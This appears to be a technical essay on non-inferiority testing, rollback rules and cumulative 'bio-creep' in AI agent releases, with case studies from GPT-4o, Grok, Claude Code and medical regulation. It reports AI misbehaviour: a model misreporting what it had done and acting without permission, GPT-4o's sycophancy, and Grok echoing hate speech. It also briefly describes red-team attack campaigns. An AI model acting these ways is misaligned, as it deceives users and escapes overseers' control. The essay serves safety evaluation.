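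A developer could run a non-inferiority test on attack campaigns, giving attackers the same time and tools against each configuration. Suppose attackers make the current coding assistant destroy data in 20% of campaigns, and the developer sets a margin of 10 percentage points. The test would need about 250 separate campaigns per configuration for a 2.5% error rate and 80% power. Human experts could rarely run that many, so the developer would have to rely on automated attackers, and the result would cover only the attacks they can find.

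The attackers must also be free to adapt to the candidate. Prompts developed against the old scaffold may fail against the new one only because its instructions and message format are different. Replaying them would make the candidate look safer, even if an attacker writing new prompts could break it as easily as the old one.

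## Acting on the result before and after release

Before running the test, a developer should decide how it will act on each possible result, for the same reason that it fixes the margin beforehand. Otherwise, a disappointing result leads to negotiation with the team that built the candidate and has already planned its release. The developer also has to keep measuring after release, because AI companies have repeatedly had to reverse modest changes within days or weeks.

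### What each result should lead to

A pass permits release only under the conditions of the test, and only if the candidate has also met any absolute limits. If the coding assistant's developer tested the new scaffold with professional programmers, four agents and human approval of database changes, the pass covers only that set-up. Removing the approval step would create a new candidate, even if the scaffold stayed the same.

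If the candidate fails the test, the developer repairs or abandons it. A paired test identifies the tasks on which the candidate behaved harmfully and the old version did not, and repairs can start there. The repaired version needs new test tasks, since the team will have fitted it to the old ones.

OpenAI abandoned the release of GPT-6.1 Astra in September 2026 after the model regressed in two areas. Zeff (2026), in the Wall Street Journal article *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns*, reported that it was better than earlier models at finishing difficult tasks unaided, but that it was not always honest with users about what it had done and pushed ahead with tasks without asking permission. Zeff mentions no margin, and the case involved a new model rather than a new scaffold, but OpenAI did not let the gain in capability make up for the regressions.

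After an inconclusive result, the developer can collect more data, release the candidate more narrowly or refuse it. More data can be expensive. The earlier result was a rise of 0.3 percentage points (pp), with an interval from −0.2 to +0.8 and a margin of 0.5 pp. If the true rise is 0.3 pp, the developer needs about 83,000 tasks per configuration for an 80% chance of passing, so repairing the scaffold may be cheaper. The developer should also plan for any extra data collection before the first test. Doubling the sample and testing again raises the chance of a false approval from 2.5% to about 4%, unless the developer uses a wider interval (about 97.1% instead of 95%) in both tests.

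The developer could limit the release to projects with backups, or to some customers. If a tenth of the traffic went to the new scaffold, a rise of 0.8 percentage points would cause 80 more harmful actions a month, well within the budget of 500. Each customer on the new scaffold would still face the higher risk, so the developer should ask for volunteers and tell them about the result.

Widening the margin is not an acceptable response to this result, because a margin of 0.9 pp would turn it into a pass without any new evidence about the scaffold. A developer that now thinks 0.5 pp was too strict can propose a different margin for future candidates.

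### Guardrail metrics at Spotify

Spotify decides on software releases with A/B tests, which randomly give some users the new version and others the old one. It uses non-inferiority tests for guardrail metrics, the measures that a change must not damage while it improves something else. Spotify's *What is a Non-inferiority Test?* gives the example of a team that will tolerate pages loading up to 50 milliseconds more slowly. The new version passes if the interval for the slowdown runs from 5 to 35 milliseconds, and the result is inconclusive if it runs from 5 to 65. Teams can set one margin per metric for a whole area of the product. Spotify's *What is a Non-inferiority Margin?* says this prevents them from choosing the margin after they see the results.

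Schultzberg, Ankargren and Frånberg (2024), in *Risk-aware product decisions in A/B tests with multiple metrics*, set out the full rule that Spotify's experimentation platform uses. A team should release a change only if it meets all of these conditions:

- At least one success metric is significantly better.
- Every guardrail metric is significantly non-inferior.
- No metric is significantly worse.
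- No check on the quality of the experiment fails, such as a check that users were split between the versions in the intended proportions.

A good change can easily fail one of these tests. In a simulation with five success metrics and five guardrails, all independent, truly good changes passed the rule only about 26% of the time when each test had the usual 80% power. After Schultzberg and colleagues corrected the design, mainly by raising the power of each test to about 97%, they passed 86% of the time.

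The third condition relies on an inferiority test, which blocks a change only if the data show harm. Spotify's *What is an Inferiority Test?* reports that the company rolls back 42% of its experiments after guardrail metrics detect a regression, and that many of those detections come from inferiority tests. But like any search for a significant difference, an inferiority test can miss real harm. If the coding assistant's new scaffold were worse by exactly the margin, 0.5 pp, an inferiority test with 5,000 tasks per configuration and a 5% error rate would block it only about half the time, whereas a non-inferiority test would block it 97.5% of the time.

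Spotify recommends that inexperienced teams start with inferiority tests, which do not require them to choose a margin. The weakness of these tests is that they let a team release any change that has not been shown to be harmful. Schultzberg and colleagues acknowledge this, and say they chose inferiority tests for some metrics to keep experiments simple for non-technical staff. That is a sensible compromise for page-loading times, but not for failures as serious as deleted databases.

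### Recording a loss inside the margin

Spotify has published conflicting advice on candidates that are measurably worse but still inside the margin. In its explanation of non-inferiority tests, the company treats one such case, the slowdown of 5 to 35 milliseconds, as fit for release. Under the rule in the paper by Schultzberg and colleagues, the same result would block the release in an experiment with only a few metrics, because the new version is significantly slower. They recommend testing for both non-inferiority and significant deterioration to protect against margins that are wider than necessary.

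Their rule has a drawback in very large tests, where even a trivial loss is statistically significant. With a million tasks per configuration, a rise in harm of 0.05 pp would usually block the coding assistant's new scaffold, although it is only a tenth of the margin. The developer could instead allow the release and record the loss. In the earlier example of a rise between 0.1 and 0.45 pp, the developer should record that the new scaffold does more harm than the old one, probably about 300 more harmful actions a month and possibly 450. A named person should accept that loss in return for a stated benefit, and the developer should deduct it from the harm budget.

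If the record contains only the word "passed", support staff will not expect the extra lost files, and the next team will treat a harm rate of 2.3% as normal without knowing that it was recently 2%.

### The sign-off record

The record has to identify exactly what the developer tested, and a model's name is not enough. *Your Agent Changed Under the Model Name* (highlearningrate, 2026), a newsletter article on AI engineering, recommends storing the scaffold, prompts, context policy, reasoning effort, routing, tool policy and review policy with every evaluation. *The AI Incident Response Playbook* (tianpan.co, 2026) adds that nobody should be able to edit a prompt version after its release, only replace it with a new one. Otherwise, "version 12" in the record may differ from the version 12 that users now have.

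A completed record for the coding assistant might look like this:

| Entry | Example |
|---|---|
| Configurations | Exact versions of every component, for both reference and candidate |
| Scope of approval | Professional programmers; up to four agents; up to 110,000 hazard-prone tasks a month |
| Harm and margin | Recoverable harms, 0.5 pp, from a budget of 500 more a month |
| Harms not measured | Leaked passwords, because the assistant has no network access |
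| Test | 19,000 tasks, each run on both configurations; the deliberately weakened version failed, as it should |
| Result | +0.3 pp (+0.1 to +0.45); passes with a recorded loss |
| Earlier attempts | One, which failed because agents overwrote each other's files |
| Objections | One reviewer thought the agents ignored warnings too readily |
| Decision | Who approved it, what benefit justified the loss, and when the approval expires |
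| Rollback | Thresholds, the person responsible and the fallback |

The entries on unmeasured harms and objections are easy to leave out because they have no numbers, but they would have been the most useful entries in the GPT-4o case described below.

### Releasing in stages

Test tasks never match real use perfectly, so the developer should release the candidate to a small share of customers first and keep a random control group on the reference. Both groups should run over the same period, as in the test, so that outside changes affect them equally. The developer should assign each customer to only one version, because two versions working on the same files would interfere with each other.

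A very small first stage can detect only a very large increase in harmful actions. With 1% of traffic for a week, the new scaffold would handle about 230 hazard-prone tasks and cause about five harmful actions even if it were no worse than the old one. With 10% of traffic for a month, it would handle 10,000 tasks, and the control group would handle 90,000. If the tasks were independent and the developer detected every harm, a scaffold that was no worse would have about a 92% chance of passing against the 0.5 pp margin. If the scaffold were 1 pp worse, this stage would cause 100 more harmful actions, compared with 1,000 for a month of full release.

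Teams will look at the results before a month has passed, and they should. But repeated looks at an ordinary test make both false alarms and false approvals more likely. Ten evenly spaced looks raise the chance of a false alarm from 2.5% to about 10%. Sequential tests solve this by requiring stronger evidence at each look. One common version, with ten looks and an overall error rate of 2.5%, raises the alarm only when the measured rise exceeds 2.56 standard errors, instead of the usual 1.96.

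For the coding assistant, the first look would come after about 1,000 tasks on the new scaffold. At that point, 32 or more harmful actions would trigger the alarm, compared with the 20 normally expected. By the tenth look, a measured rise of 0.38 percentage points would be enough to trigger it.

In their simulation, Schultzberg and colleagues used sequential tests with ten looks to detect deterioration, but tested non-inferiority only once, at the end. This suits safety decisions because the developer can stop the release early if it finds harm, but has to wait for the planned amount of data before approving a wider release. A scaffold released with a recorded loss needs an alarm that compares the rise with the loss the developer accepted, because with enough traffic the ordinary alarm would eventually sound even if the loss were no larger than expected.

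### Harms that nobody reports

Unreported harms shrink the measured difference in a live comparison, just as harms that a grader misses do in a test. If customers report one harmful action in five, a true rise of 1 percentage point appears as 0.2 percentage points. Some harms go unreported for months. A customer may not notice a leaked password until someone uses it, and there may be nobody watching when an automated process feeds the assistant's output into another program.

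The developer needs sources of data that do not depend on complaints. Software can log every deletion and check whether someone approved it. Reviewers can examine a random sample of sessions from both groups without knowing which version produced each one. For harms that take time to appear, the developer can hold the release at one stage for a fixed period before widening it.

Live data are least reliable when users like the harmful behaviour, which is what happened at OpenAI in April 2025.

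### GPT-4o: a harm without a release test

OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT on 24 and 25 April 2025. ChatGPT then had 500 million weekly users, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. The updated model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions. OpenAI had retrained the model, which is a bigger change than a new prompt, but it expected the update to be fairly subtle.

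*Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes OpenAI's decision to release a model that turned out to be sycophantic. The offline tests generally looked good, and the small group of users in the A/B test seemed to like the model, but some expert testers felt that its behaviour was "slightly off". OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy, even though its staff had discussed the risk and its researchers were studying related problems. It released the model because users liked it, despite the testers' doubts, and later called this the wrong decision.

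A margin on the existing measures would not have stopped the release, because the model did well on them. The A/B test may even have counted sycophancy in the model's favor. It relied partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and OpenAI had added the same kind of rating to the model's training. The company believes this helped weaken the training signal that had kept sycophancy in check. When a developer trains a model on a measure and then uses the same measure to approve it, the test is unlikely to reveal problems that the training caused.

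If OpenAI had measured sycophancy, a margin could have helped a great deal, because the change was large enough for the company to recognise within three days of starting the release. The testers' unease should have prompted OpenAI to build a sycophancy test before the launch. OpenAI has since promised to add such tests to its release process and to block launches on qualitative evidence, even when the metrics look good.

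The update also shows why a developer has to test all the changes together. OpenAI had tested several changes separately and each looked beneficial, but it suspects that the combination caused the problem. The system message may also have contributed. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* quotes Aidan McLaughlin, a model designer at OpenAI, as writing that the update first launched with a system message that had "unintended behavior effects".

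### Grok: a prompt change that nobody intended

On 7 July 2025, xAI updated some of the code around Grok, the chatbot that answers posts on the social network X, without changing the model. Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* quotes xAI's explanation that the update accidentally gave Grok a set of deprecated instructions. They were active for 16 hours, until xAI disabled the bot on X.

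xAI then removed and restored parts of the instructions to find out which of them had caused the trouble, and identified three. One told Grok to speak plainly and not be afraid of offending people who are politically correct. Another told it to reflect the tone and context of the post it was answering. A third told it to reply like a human and keep the conversation engaging. In a thread that contained hate speech, these instructions led Grok to match and reinforce what users had written. They sound fairly harmless on paper.

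xAI says it normally tests Grok together with its prompt and tools before it releases changes. Its explanation does not mention whether it tested this update. Any serious test of the resulting configuration on hostile threads would probably have revealed the problem, with almost any sensible margin. But a rule that requires a test whenever someone edits the prompt would not have applied, since nobody had deliberately edited it. The remedy is to compare the complete instructions that reach the model with the version in the sign-off record, and to block the release automatically if they differ.

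An earlier incident at xAI exposed a similar weakness. Fortune (2025) reported in February that someone at the company had added an instruction to Grok's system prompt to ignore sources that accused Elon Musk or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation. Users found the instruction because xAI lets them read the prompt, and the company removed it. A non-inferiority margin cannot help if one employee can change the prompt without any testing.

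### Claude Code: three reversals in one spring

In March and April 2026, Anthropic made three changes to Claude Code, its coding agent, and reversed or repaired all of them by 20 April. The changes made Claude Code worse rather than dangerous, but they are similar to those this method is meant for. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* describes each in detail.

On 4 March, Anthropic lowered the agent's default reasoning effort from high to medium. Its own tests had shown slightly worse results but much shorter waiting times, and it judged the trade worthwhile. Users disagreed, and Anthropic restored the old default on 7 April. With a non-inferiority margin, Anthropic would have had to decide beforehand how much quality to give up for speed, but this would have prevented the mistake only if the margin had reflected what users wanted.

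A change on 26 March was supposed to delete the agent's old reasoning once, when a user returned to a session after more than an hour. A bug made the software delete it at every later turn as well, so the agent kept forgetting why it had done things. The bug got past code reviews, automated tests and use by Anthropic's own staff, partly because it affected only sessions that had been left idle. An unrelated experiment also hid it in most sessions, even when staff tested the public version. No margin would have helped, because the tests rarely produced the conditions in which the failure occurred.

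The third change came closest to showing the value of a margin. On 16 April, Anthropic added a line to the system prompt that limited the agent to 25 words between tool calls and, for most tasks, 100 words in its final reply. It had tested the line for several weeks without finding a regression. After complaints, it ran broader tests, one of which showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7. Anthropic removed the line four days after releasing it. A 2% margin on that test would have blocked the change and a 5% margin might have let it through, but the original tests did not include it, so neither margin would have had any effect.

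Because the three changes reached different users at different times, the reports of problems looked like ordinary user complaints at first. A control group that kept the old configuration could have made each decline easier to recognise. Anthropic now plans to run broad tests on every change to Claude Code's system prompt. It also plans to add waiting periods and release gradually when a change might reduce the agent's intelligence.

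OpenAI had similar trouble with its coding agent, Codex, that July. The highlearningrate newsletter reports that version 0.144.2 restored an earlier prompt and tool behaviour for the Guardian review feature after a regression. The newsletter gives no measurements, so the case shows only that OpenAI thought a prompt change was bad enough to undo.

### Rollback rules

The developer should write its rollback rules before release, when nobody yet has a failing product to defend. For the coding assistant, they might be:

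- Stop widening the release if the measured rise in harm exceeds 0.5 pp at any look.
- Return to the old scaffold if the sequential test raises the alarm.
- Switch the new scaffold off at once if a single database deletion bypasses the approval step.

The first rule will sometimes trigger by chance. At the first check, after 1,000 tasks, it would halt an equally safe scaffold about one time in seven. This is acceptable because a false alarm only causes a delay. The last rule needs no statistics because the approval step should make such a deletion impossible.

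One named person with the authority to roll back the release alone must be on duty at all hours. Restarting the release should require approval from more than one person, including someone from the safety team. The product manager should not be the person on rollback duty, because they have the most to lose from a rollback.

The fastest remedy may be untested. When OpenAI recognised the problem with GPT-4o on a Sunday, it changed the system prompt that night and began restoring the old model on Monday, which took about 24 hours. An emergency prompt is a new candidate configuration, and nobody has time to test it properly. It is a reasonable stopgap during the rollback, but the developer should not keep it just because complaints have stopped.

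A developer restoring the old version must also decide what to do with work in progress. tianpan.co gives the example of 400 conversations under way when a company withdraws a bad prompt. Switching them over immediately may confuse the agent, and letting them finish prolongs the harm. The coding assistant's developer could revoke the agents' permission to delete or overwrite anything, let customers save their work and then restart each session on the old scaffold.

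Sometimes the developer cannot return to the old configuration because the provider has withdrawn the model or the new scaffold has converted customers' data into a format that the old one cannot read. The developer can reduce this risk by keeping the old configuration running for the control group until the observation period ends, and by practising the rollback before release. It also needs a fallback that does not depend on the old configuration, such as a read-only assistant or one that asks a person to approve every change, and should test that fallback against an absolute limit in advance. If no fallback is safe enough, the last resort is to turn the product off, as xAI did with Grok on X.

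A developer should require stronger evidence for a release it cannot reverse, for example by using a larger safety buffer inside the margin or a longer first stage. After any rollback, the developer still has to find and tell the customers whom the candidate harmed, including those who have not noticed the harm.

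## How allowed losses add up over successive changes

A new scaffold that passes its test and goes into use normally becomes the reference configuration for the next change. If it raised the coding assistant's harm rate from 2% to 2.3%, the next candidate has to stay within 0.5 percentage points (pp) of 2.3%, not of the original 2%. A product can therefore become much more harmful through a series of changes that each pass a sound test. Drug researchers call this gradual decline bio-creep.

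### The arithmetic of small losses

Suppose the developer releases twelve changes in a year and compares each only with the one before. If every change adds the full margin of 0.5 pp, the harm rate reaches

$$2\% + 12 \times 0.5\text{ pp} = 8\%$$

A relative margin of 25% compounds, so it can do even more damage:

$$2\% \times 1.25^{12} \approx 2\% \times 14.6 \approx 29\%$$

At 100,000 hazard-prone tasks a month, that means 8,000 or 29,000 harmful actions instead of 2,000.

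These worst cases are very unlikely, because a change that adds the whole margin passes only about 2.5% of the time. Smaller losses pass more often. With 12,300 tasks per configuration, a change that is truly 0.25 pp worse passes about 29% of the time. If a team proposed twelve such changes in a year, three or four would pass and the harm rate would rise by about 0.9 pp. That is about 900 more harmful actions a month, compared with the 500 the developer had decided to tolerate.

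More precise tests do not solve this problem. Running more tasks helps the developer approve harmless changes, but it also makes the developer more likely to approve a change whose loss is just inside the margin. With 308,000 tasks per configuration, a change that is truly 0.4 pp worse passes 80% of the time. If every test were equally precise, twelve such proposals would add almost 4 pp on average.

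Losses add up when most of the proposed changes make the assistant less safe, for example because the team keeps removing checks to make it faster or cheaper. Suppose instead that six of the twelve changes each lower the harm rate by 0.25 pp and the other six each raise it by 0.25 pp. The test passes nearly all the improvements and less than a third of the others, so the harm rate falls by about 1 pp over the year.

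### False approvals also accumulate

Every test of an unacceptable candidate gives it another chance to pass by luck. Sun, Zeng and Wang (2026), in *Lifetime-valid decisions by continually evolving AI analysts*, give the formula. If each of $G$ unacceptable candidates independently passes with probability $\eta$, the chance that at least one of them passes is

$$1-(1-\eta)^G$$

If twenty candidates each have a true worsening equal to the margin, the chance that at least one passes is 64% with a 5% error rate and 40% with a 2.5% error rate. A team that retests one such candidate on fresh tasks after every failure also has about an even chance of a pass within 14 attempts at a 5% error rate, or 28 at 2.5%.

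Sun and colleagues deal with this by dividing a lifetime risk $\delta$ among all future tests. Apart from a small reserve, test number $r$ receives

$$\delta_r = \frac{6\,\delta}{\pi^2 r^2}$$

and these shares never add up to more than $\delta$, however many tests there are. With a lifetime risk of 5%, the coding assistant's first test could have an error rate of about 3% and its tenth only 0.03%. The tenth test would need about 28,600 tasks per configuration and the hundredth about 45,000, so the cost grows slowly. A developer that only wanted to limit the risk year by year could split 5% evenly over 20 tests, each with about 20,900 tasks. Failed tests use up their share too, because otherwise a team could keep trying for free.

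Sun and colleagues tested their method on two AI systems that analyse data. One judged whether two drug products deliver the same amount of drug to the body, and the other decided whether a company should launch a product feature. In each of ten rounds, Claude Sonnet 5.5 proposed a change to the system. The target was a false positive rate of at most 5%. When every proposal went into use without a check, the false positive rate reached 9.8% for the first system and 18.3% for the second. With the method, the rate stayed at or below 4.5%, and the systems kept 82% and 96% of the statistical power the best valid updates could have provided.

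The method also stops allowed losses from building up, because it holds every version to the same fixed ceiling. Sun and colleagues could enforce that ceiling easily by simulating data for which they knew the right answer. The coding assistant's developer, however, has to measure harm in realistic tasks, and an error budget alone would not stop a series of small, correctly approved losses from adding up.

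### Policies for approving a series of updates

In their 2019 study of medical software, Feng and colleagues compared several ways of choosing the reference. They judged each version by its sensitivity (the share of sick patients it identifies) and its specificity (the share of healthy patients it clears).

They describe the possible updates with an acceptability graph, in which each version is a point and an arrow runs from one version to another if the second is an acceptable replacement for the first. Under the condition they proposed, a replacement is acceptable if it is non-inferior on both measures, here with a margin $\epsilon$, and better on at least one. Two arrows in a row do not guarantee a direct arrow from the first version to the third. In one simulation, with $\epsilon$ at 5 pp, each update loses 2.5 pp on one measure and gains 1.25 pp on the other, and the two measures switch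 roles at the next update. Each update is acceptable, but after two of them both measures are 1.25 pp lower, so the third version is not an acceptable replacement for the first.

The study compared these policies:

- **Blind** approves every update.
- **Fixed** keeps the first version permanently.
- **Reset** tests each update against the most recently approved version.
- **Baseline** tests each update against the first version.
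- **BAC**, short for bad approval count, tests each update against every version approved so far.
- **BABR**, short for bad approval and benchmark ratios, does the same but allows more approvals after proven improvements.

An approval is bad if the new version is an unacceptable replacement for any previously approved version. Under this definition, slow drift counts as an error even if each version was an acceptable replacement for the one before it.

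BAC uses gate-keeping, which compares a candidate with the approved versions from oldest to newest and stops at the first failure. A bad candidate can get through only by passing the first comparison it ought to fail, so each comparison can use the full error rate. BAC also uses alpha-investing, which sets a fixed allowance for the tolerated error rate, alpha. Each new candidate's tests use part of the allowance, and that part is restored when the tests drop out of a moving window of time. In the simulations, the window covered 15 time points and the allowance was 0.2, which keeps the expected number of bad approvals in any window to 0.2 or less. With an endless window, the allowance would never be restored, and BAC would eventually approve almost nothing.

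BABR's allowance can increase when an update proves better than the current benchmark and becomes the new one. Feng and colleagues tied the increase to benchmarks rather than approvals because a manufacturer could easily inflate the number of approvals by switching back and forth between two versions that are each acceptable replacements for the other.

The table gives the results of two simulations, each averaged over 50 runs. "Bad approvals" means the highest average number in any window. In the gradual decline simulation, every update came from the pattern described above. In the rise and fall simulation, the proposed versions improved for 15 time points, then alternated between worsening for ten time points and improving for ten.

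| Policy | Gradual decline: bad approvals | Gradual decline: final sensitivity | Rise and fall: bad approvals | Rise and fall: final sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blind | Not reported | Not reported | 15.00 | 71.1% |
| Fixed | 0 | 78.8% | 0 | 69.7% |
| Reset | 1.18 | 71.5% | 0.02 | 80.1% |
| Baseline | 0.06 | 77.9% | 6.30 | 74.9% |
| BAC | 0 | 77.8% | 0 | 79.9% |
| BABR | 0 | 77.7% | 0 | 79.9% |

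Under Reset, both measures fell by about 7 percentage points during the gradual decline. This exceeded the margin, so the final version would have failed a direct comparison with the first. Baseline largely prevented the decline because its reference stayed fixed.

When quality rose and fell, Baseline did worst of the policies that test updates. The software soon became much better than its first version, which Baseline used as its reference, so even an update that made the software much worse could still pass. Baseline approved about 43 versions, compared with about 3 under BAC. Reset did well because its reference improved along with the software.

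BAC and BABR made no bad approvals in either case, but they were slower to accept improvements. In another simulation, the developer retrained its model on more and more data, which usually improved it. Average sensitivity over the whole period was 82.5% under BAC, 84.0% under Reset and 92.2% under Blind, although all three finished at about 95%. Feng and colleagues simulated diagnostic accuracy, so their figures can't be used to estimate how fast harm would build up in an AI agent. But the weaknesses of Reset and Baseline come from their choice of reference, so they would apply to an agent too.

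### When the population changes

The guarantees behind BAC and BABR assume that patients and data sources stay the same. Feng and colleagues also simulated a case in which updates that were worse on average looked better at certain times. BAC finished with a specificity of 63.2%, compared with 77.2% for the first version left unchanged. Feng and colleagues recommend checking that the ranking of versions is reasonably stable before using either policy. They also suggest that experts review the software thoroughly every couple of years, with the automatic policy handling updates in between.

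Feng (2020), in *Learning how to approve updates to machine learning algorithms in non-stationary settings*, assumes only that the population changes gradually, not that it stays constant. The approval system learns from incoming data how readily to trust new versions, and it can have the software abstain from a prediction for a fixed penalty. Together, these keep the average risk over the whole period below the abstention penalty plus a margin. For the coding assistant, abstaining could mean handing a task to a person. But the guarantee covers only the average, so a good month can offset a bad one. The developer would also have to determine the true outcomes of a sample of tasks at every stage.

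### Bio-creep in drug trials

Drug researchers have discussed bio-creep for decades, but direct evidence of how often it happens is limited. In *Bio-Creep in Non-Inferiority Clinical Trials*, Everson-Stewart and Emerson (2010) simulated chains of 11 trials, one against a placebo and then ten non-inferiority trials. Each new drug had to keep half the effect of the drug it was compared with. If the older drug worked equally well in every trial, bio-creep was rare. In most settings, fewer than 2% of chains led to approval of an ineffective drug, and the highest figure was 6%.

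The results were worse when the share of patients who could benefit fell steadily from one trial to the next. Up to 16.3% of chains then led to the approval of an ineffective drug, and up to 4.9% to the approval of a harmful one. Larger trials helped less in this case. The chains that led to these approvals tended to begin with a placebo trial that had greatly overestimated the first drug's effect, which made every later comparison easier to pass.

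In one setting with falling benefits, no chain led to the approval of an ineffective drug when the effects of new drugs came from a fixed range, but 23.3% of chains did when each new drug was on average slightly weaker than the current standard. AI developers usually build each configuration from the last one, so a series of cost-saving changes is more like the second case.

Wide margins add to the danger. *Current issues in non-inferiority trials* (Fleming, 2008) describes three generations of antifungal drugs. The first was approved in the 1970s based on trials with fewer than 100 patients, which did not reliably show a benefit. The second matched it. The third, voriconazole, succeeded in 23.7% of patients, compared with 30.1% for the second, and its true success rate could have been 12 pp lower than the second's. An FDA advisory committee found this evidence inadequate in 2001. Voriconazole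 would have passed with a margin of 15 pp, and could then have served as the reference for a fourth drug.

Fleming also cites ear infections, chronic bronchitis and sinusitis. The FDA approved more than a dozen antibiotics for each after generations of non-inferiority trials, and he argues that some may have no real benefit while causing side effects and antibiotic resistance. *Choice of Non-Inferiority (NI) Margins Does Not Protect against Degradation*, an observational study of registered and published trials, notes that researchers may set wide margins to avoid the time and cost of very large trials.

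Careless testing can make losses add up faster. According to *Non-adherence in non-inferiority trials*, if 10% of patients switch to the other treatment, the chance of wrongly declaring non-inferiority can rise from 2.5% to between 8% and 10%. Each wrong approval lowers the standard for the next trial. An AI grader that misses many harms would have a similar effect, because part of the loss from each change would go undetected.

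The usual remedy in medicine is to keep using the original evidence when setting margins. *A victim of its own progress*, an article on trials of migraine drugs, recommends that researchers base them at least partly on the older drug's own placebo trials, and not only on later head-to-head comparisons, which may already contain an unnoticed loss.

### Chains of equivalent medical devices

Medical devices provide real examples of long chains. Under the FDA's 510(k) route, a manufacturer can market a device in the US by showing that it is "substantially equivalent" to an earlier one, known as the predicate. The predicate may have reached the market the same way.

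*Left to Their Own Devices* traces one such chain. In 1995 the FDA cleared a system that tested for illegal drugs. In 2005 it cleared software that helped diagnose autoimmune disorders, judging it equivalent to the drug-testing system. In 2008 it cleared a test for the origin of a tumour, judging it equivalent to the autoimmune software. All three use a computer to compare a sample with a database, but an error in a cancer diagnosis has very different consequences from an error in a drug screen.

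Some families of medical devices have large, complex ancestries. *The regulatory ancestral network of surgical meshes* examined 77 meshes that the FDA cleared between 2013 and 2015, and found 771 links between devices and predicates among 477 meshes. *Mapping the genealogy of medical device predicates in the United States* traced devices cleared in 2020 back to the earliest records in the database.

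A flaw in an early device can persist through every later comparison in a long chain, although the latest device is not necessarily worse, since manufacturers also fix problems along the way. *Identification of predicate creep under the 510(k) process* explains that the route depends on the assumption that the predicate is safe, and cites an estimate that about 4.3% of devices rely on a predicate that has been recalled. AI developers therefore have reason to record which approvals depend on which references, so that if an old configuration turns out to have a serious defect, they can find and retest everything they approved by comparison with it.

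China's device regulator requires a manufacturer that retrains its AI software on new data to compare it with the last registered version, according to *Understanding AI risks from its characteristics and NMPA regulation perspectives*. If performance differs significantly, the manufacturer needs a new review. Otherwise it can manage the change itself. The reference therefore stays the same through a series of minor updates, which is an advantage over a 510(k) chain. But the rule relies on an ordinary significance test, so a manufacturer could avoid review by testing too few cases to detect a difference.

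### A rule for the coding assistant

The evidence suggests keeping more than one reference. The anchor is a fixed earlier configuration that passed a full assessment, and every later candidate has to stay within a total loss budget of it. A benchmark, an idea borrowed from BABR, is the best earlier version whose improvement the developer has proved. At first, the anchor is also the benchmark. The developer could apply these limits to the coding assistant:

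| The candidate's harm rate compared with | Limit | What the limit prevents |
|---|---|---|
| The anchor, at 2% | 0.5 pp higher, for all releases together | Many small losses adding up |
| The benchmark | 0.5 pp higher | Losing a proven improvement |
| The current version | 0.5 pp higher | A sudden loss for current users |
| No other version | 3% in total | All versions becoming worse together |

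The candidate must pass against every limit. If there are no false approvals, twelve changes can then raise the harm rate to 2.5% at most, instead of 8%. The developer can run all four configurations on the same 4,700 tasks, which takes 18,800 runs, or fewer when one configuration fills several roles. BAC would take more runs because it requires running every version ever approved.

The benchmark matters once the product has improved. Suppose a better prompt cuts the harm rate from 2% to 1.2%. If the only limit were tied to the anchor, the next scaffold could raise the rate to almost 2.5%, more than double the current rate. The limit tied to the benchmark would cap it at 1.7%.

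The developer should measure the total loss by running the anchor again. Adding up the losses recorded at earlier releases is much less accurate, because the errors add up as well. With 12,300 tasks per configuration, a direct comparison has a 95% interval of about ±0.35 pp. The sum of twelve separate comparisons has an interval of about ±1.2 pp, which is too wide to show whether the developer has kept to a budget of 0.5 pp.

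A developer should let an improvement offset later losses only if it has proved the improvement. Half of all changes with no effect will look like slight improvements by chance. If the developer counted those apparent gains but dismissed the apparent losses as noise, twelve such changes would give it about 0.85 pp of false credit. Running the benchmark again on new tasks also prevents one lucky result from influencing every later decision, much as overestimates from placebo trials influenced later decisions in the simulations by Everson-Stewart and Emerson.

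This rule requires many more tasks when little of the budget is left. If the current version is 0.3 pp worse than the anchor, a new change that adds no harm has only about a 19% chance of passing with 12,300 tasks per configuration, and raising that chance to 80% would again take about 83,000. Teams would soon learn to make the assistant safer before asking for another release, which is one purpose of the budget. But the first team to release a change could use up the allowance that everyone else needs, so the board should decide how to share the budget and keep some in reserve for urgent fixes.

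At least once a year, the developer should reassess the whole product, including harms it had not previously measured. Afterwards it may choose a new anchor. Lonkar (2026), in *Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents*, proposes a bridge test for this step, in which the developer compares the new anchor directly with the old one. If replacement number $k$ allows a loss of up to $\rho_k$, and the latest candidate may be worse than the current anchor by up to $\epsilon$, then the total loss since the first anchor can be as large as

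$$\epsilon + \rho_1 + \rho_2 + \dots + \rho_K$$

If the limit is 0.5 pp and each of three anchor replacements allows another 0.2 pp, the total loss could reach 1.1 pp. Changing the anchor therefore should not automatically restart the budget. If the board wants a new allowance, it should approve one openly and compare the resulting harm with that of the original product. Lonkar tested the framework only in a statistical simulation, so nobody has yet shown how well it works on a real agent.

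### Changes that interact

Separate tests can miss harm that changes cause only in combination, as OpenAI suspects happened with GPT-4o. They can also let teams working in parallel exceed the loss budget together. If two teams each find that their own change raises harm by 0.2 pp, releasing both would add 0.4 pp even if the changes did not affect each other.

In Sun and colleagues' work on drug comparisons, two statistical tests each wrongly declared two products equivalent about 5% of the time. Trying the second test whenever the first failed to show equivalence raised that error rate to 5.87%, although each test was valid on its own.

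*Sports Agent* (2026) describes an AI system that revises its own components and sometimes merges or removes several at once. It then replays the complete new version on held-out tasks and keeps it only if the score falls by no more than a fixed amount. But the check uses the measured score without a confidence interval and compares the new version only with the one just before it, so small losses could add up to a large one over repeated rounds. Also comparing each new version with a fixed earlier version, or anchor, would limit the total loss.

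### When the anchor's model is withdrawn

An anchor that runs on a hosted model may not last. *Recursive Governance* (2026) treats a provider's new model version as a reason to discard the stored baseline, suspend the agent and repeat its validation in full. This is sensible for a high-risk agent, but it does not show how much safety the product has lost since its first release.

A bridge test, which runs the old anchor and its intended replacement side by side on new tasks, can preserve that history if the developer runs it before the old model is withdrawn. The developer should run the test when the provider announces the withdrawal and deduct any allowed loss from the remaining budget. If the old model is already gone, the developer can test only against the absolute limit, but should still carry forward the loss it had recorded, because the harm remains even if the evidence is lost.

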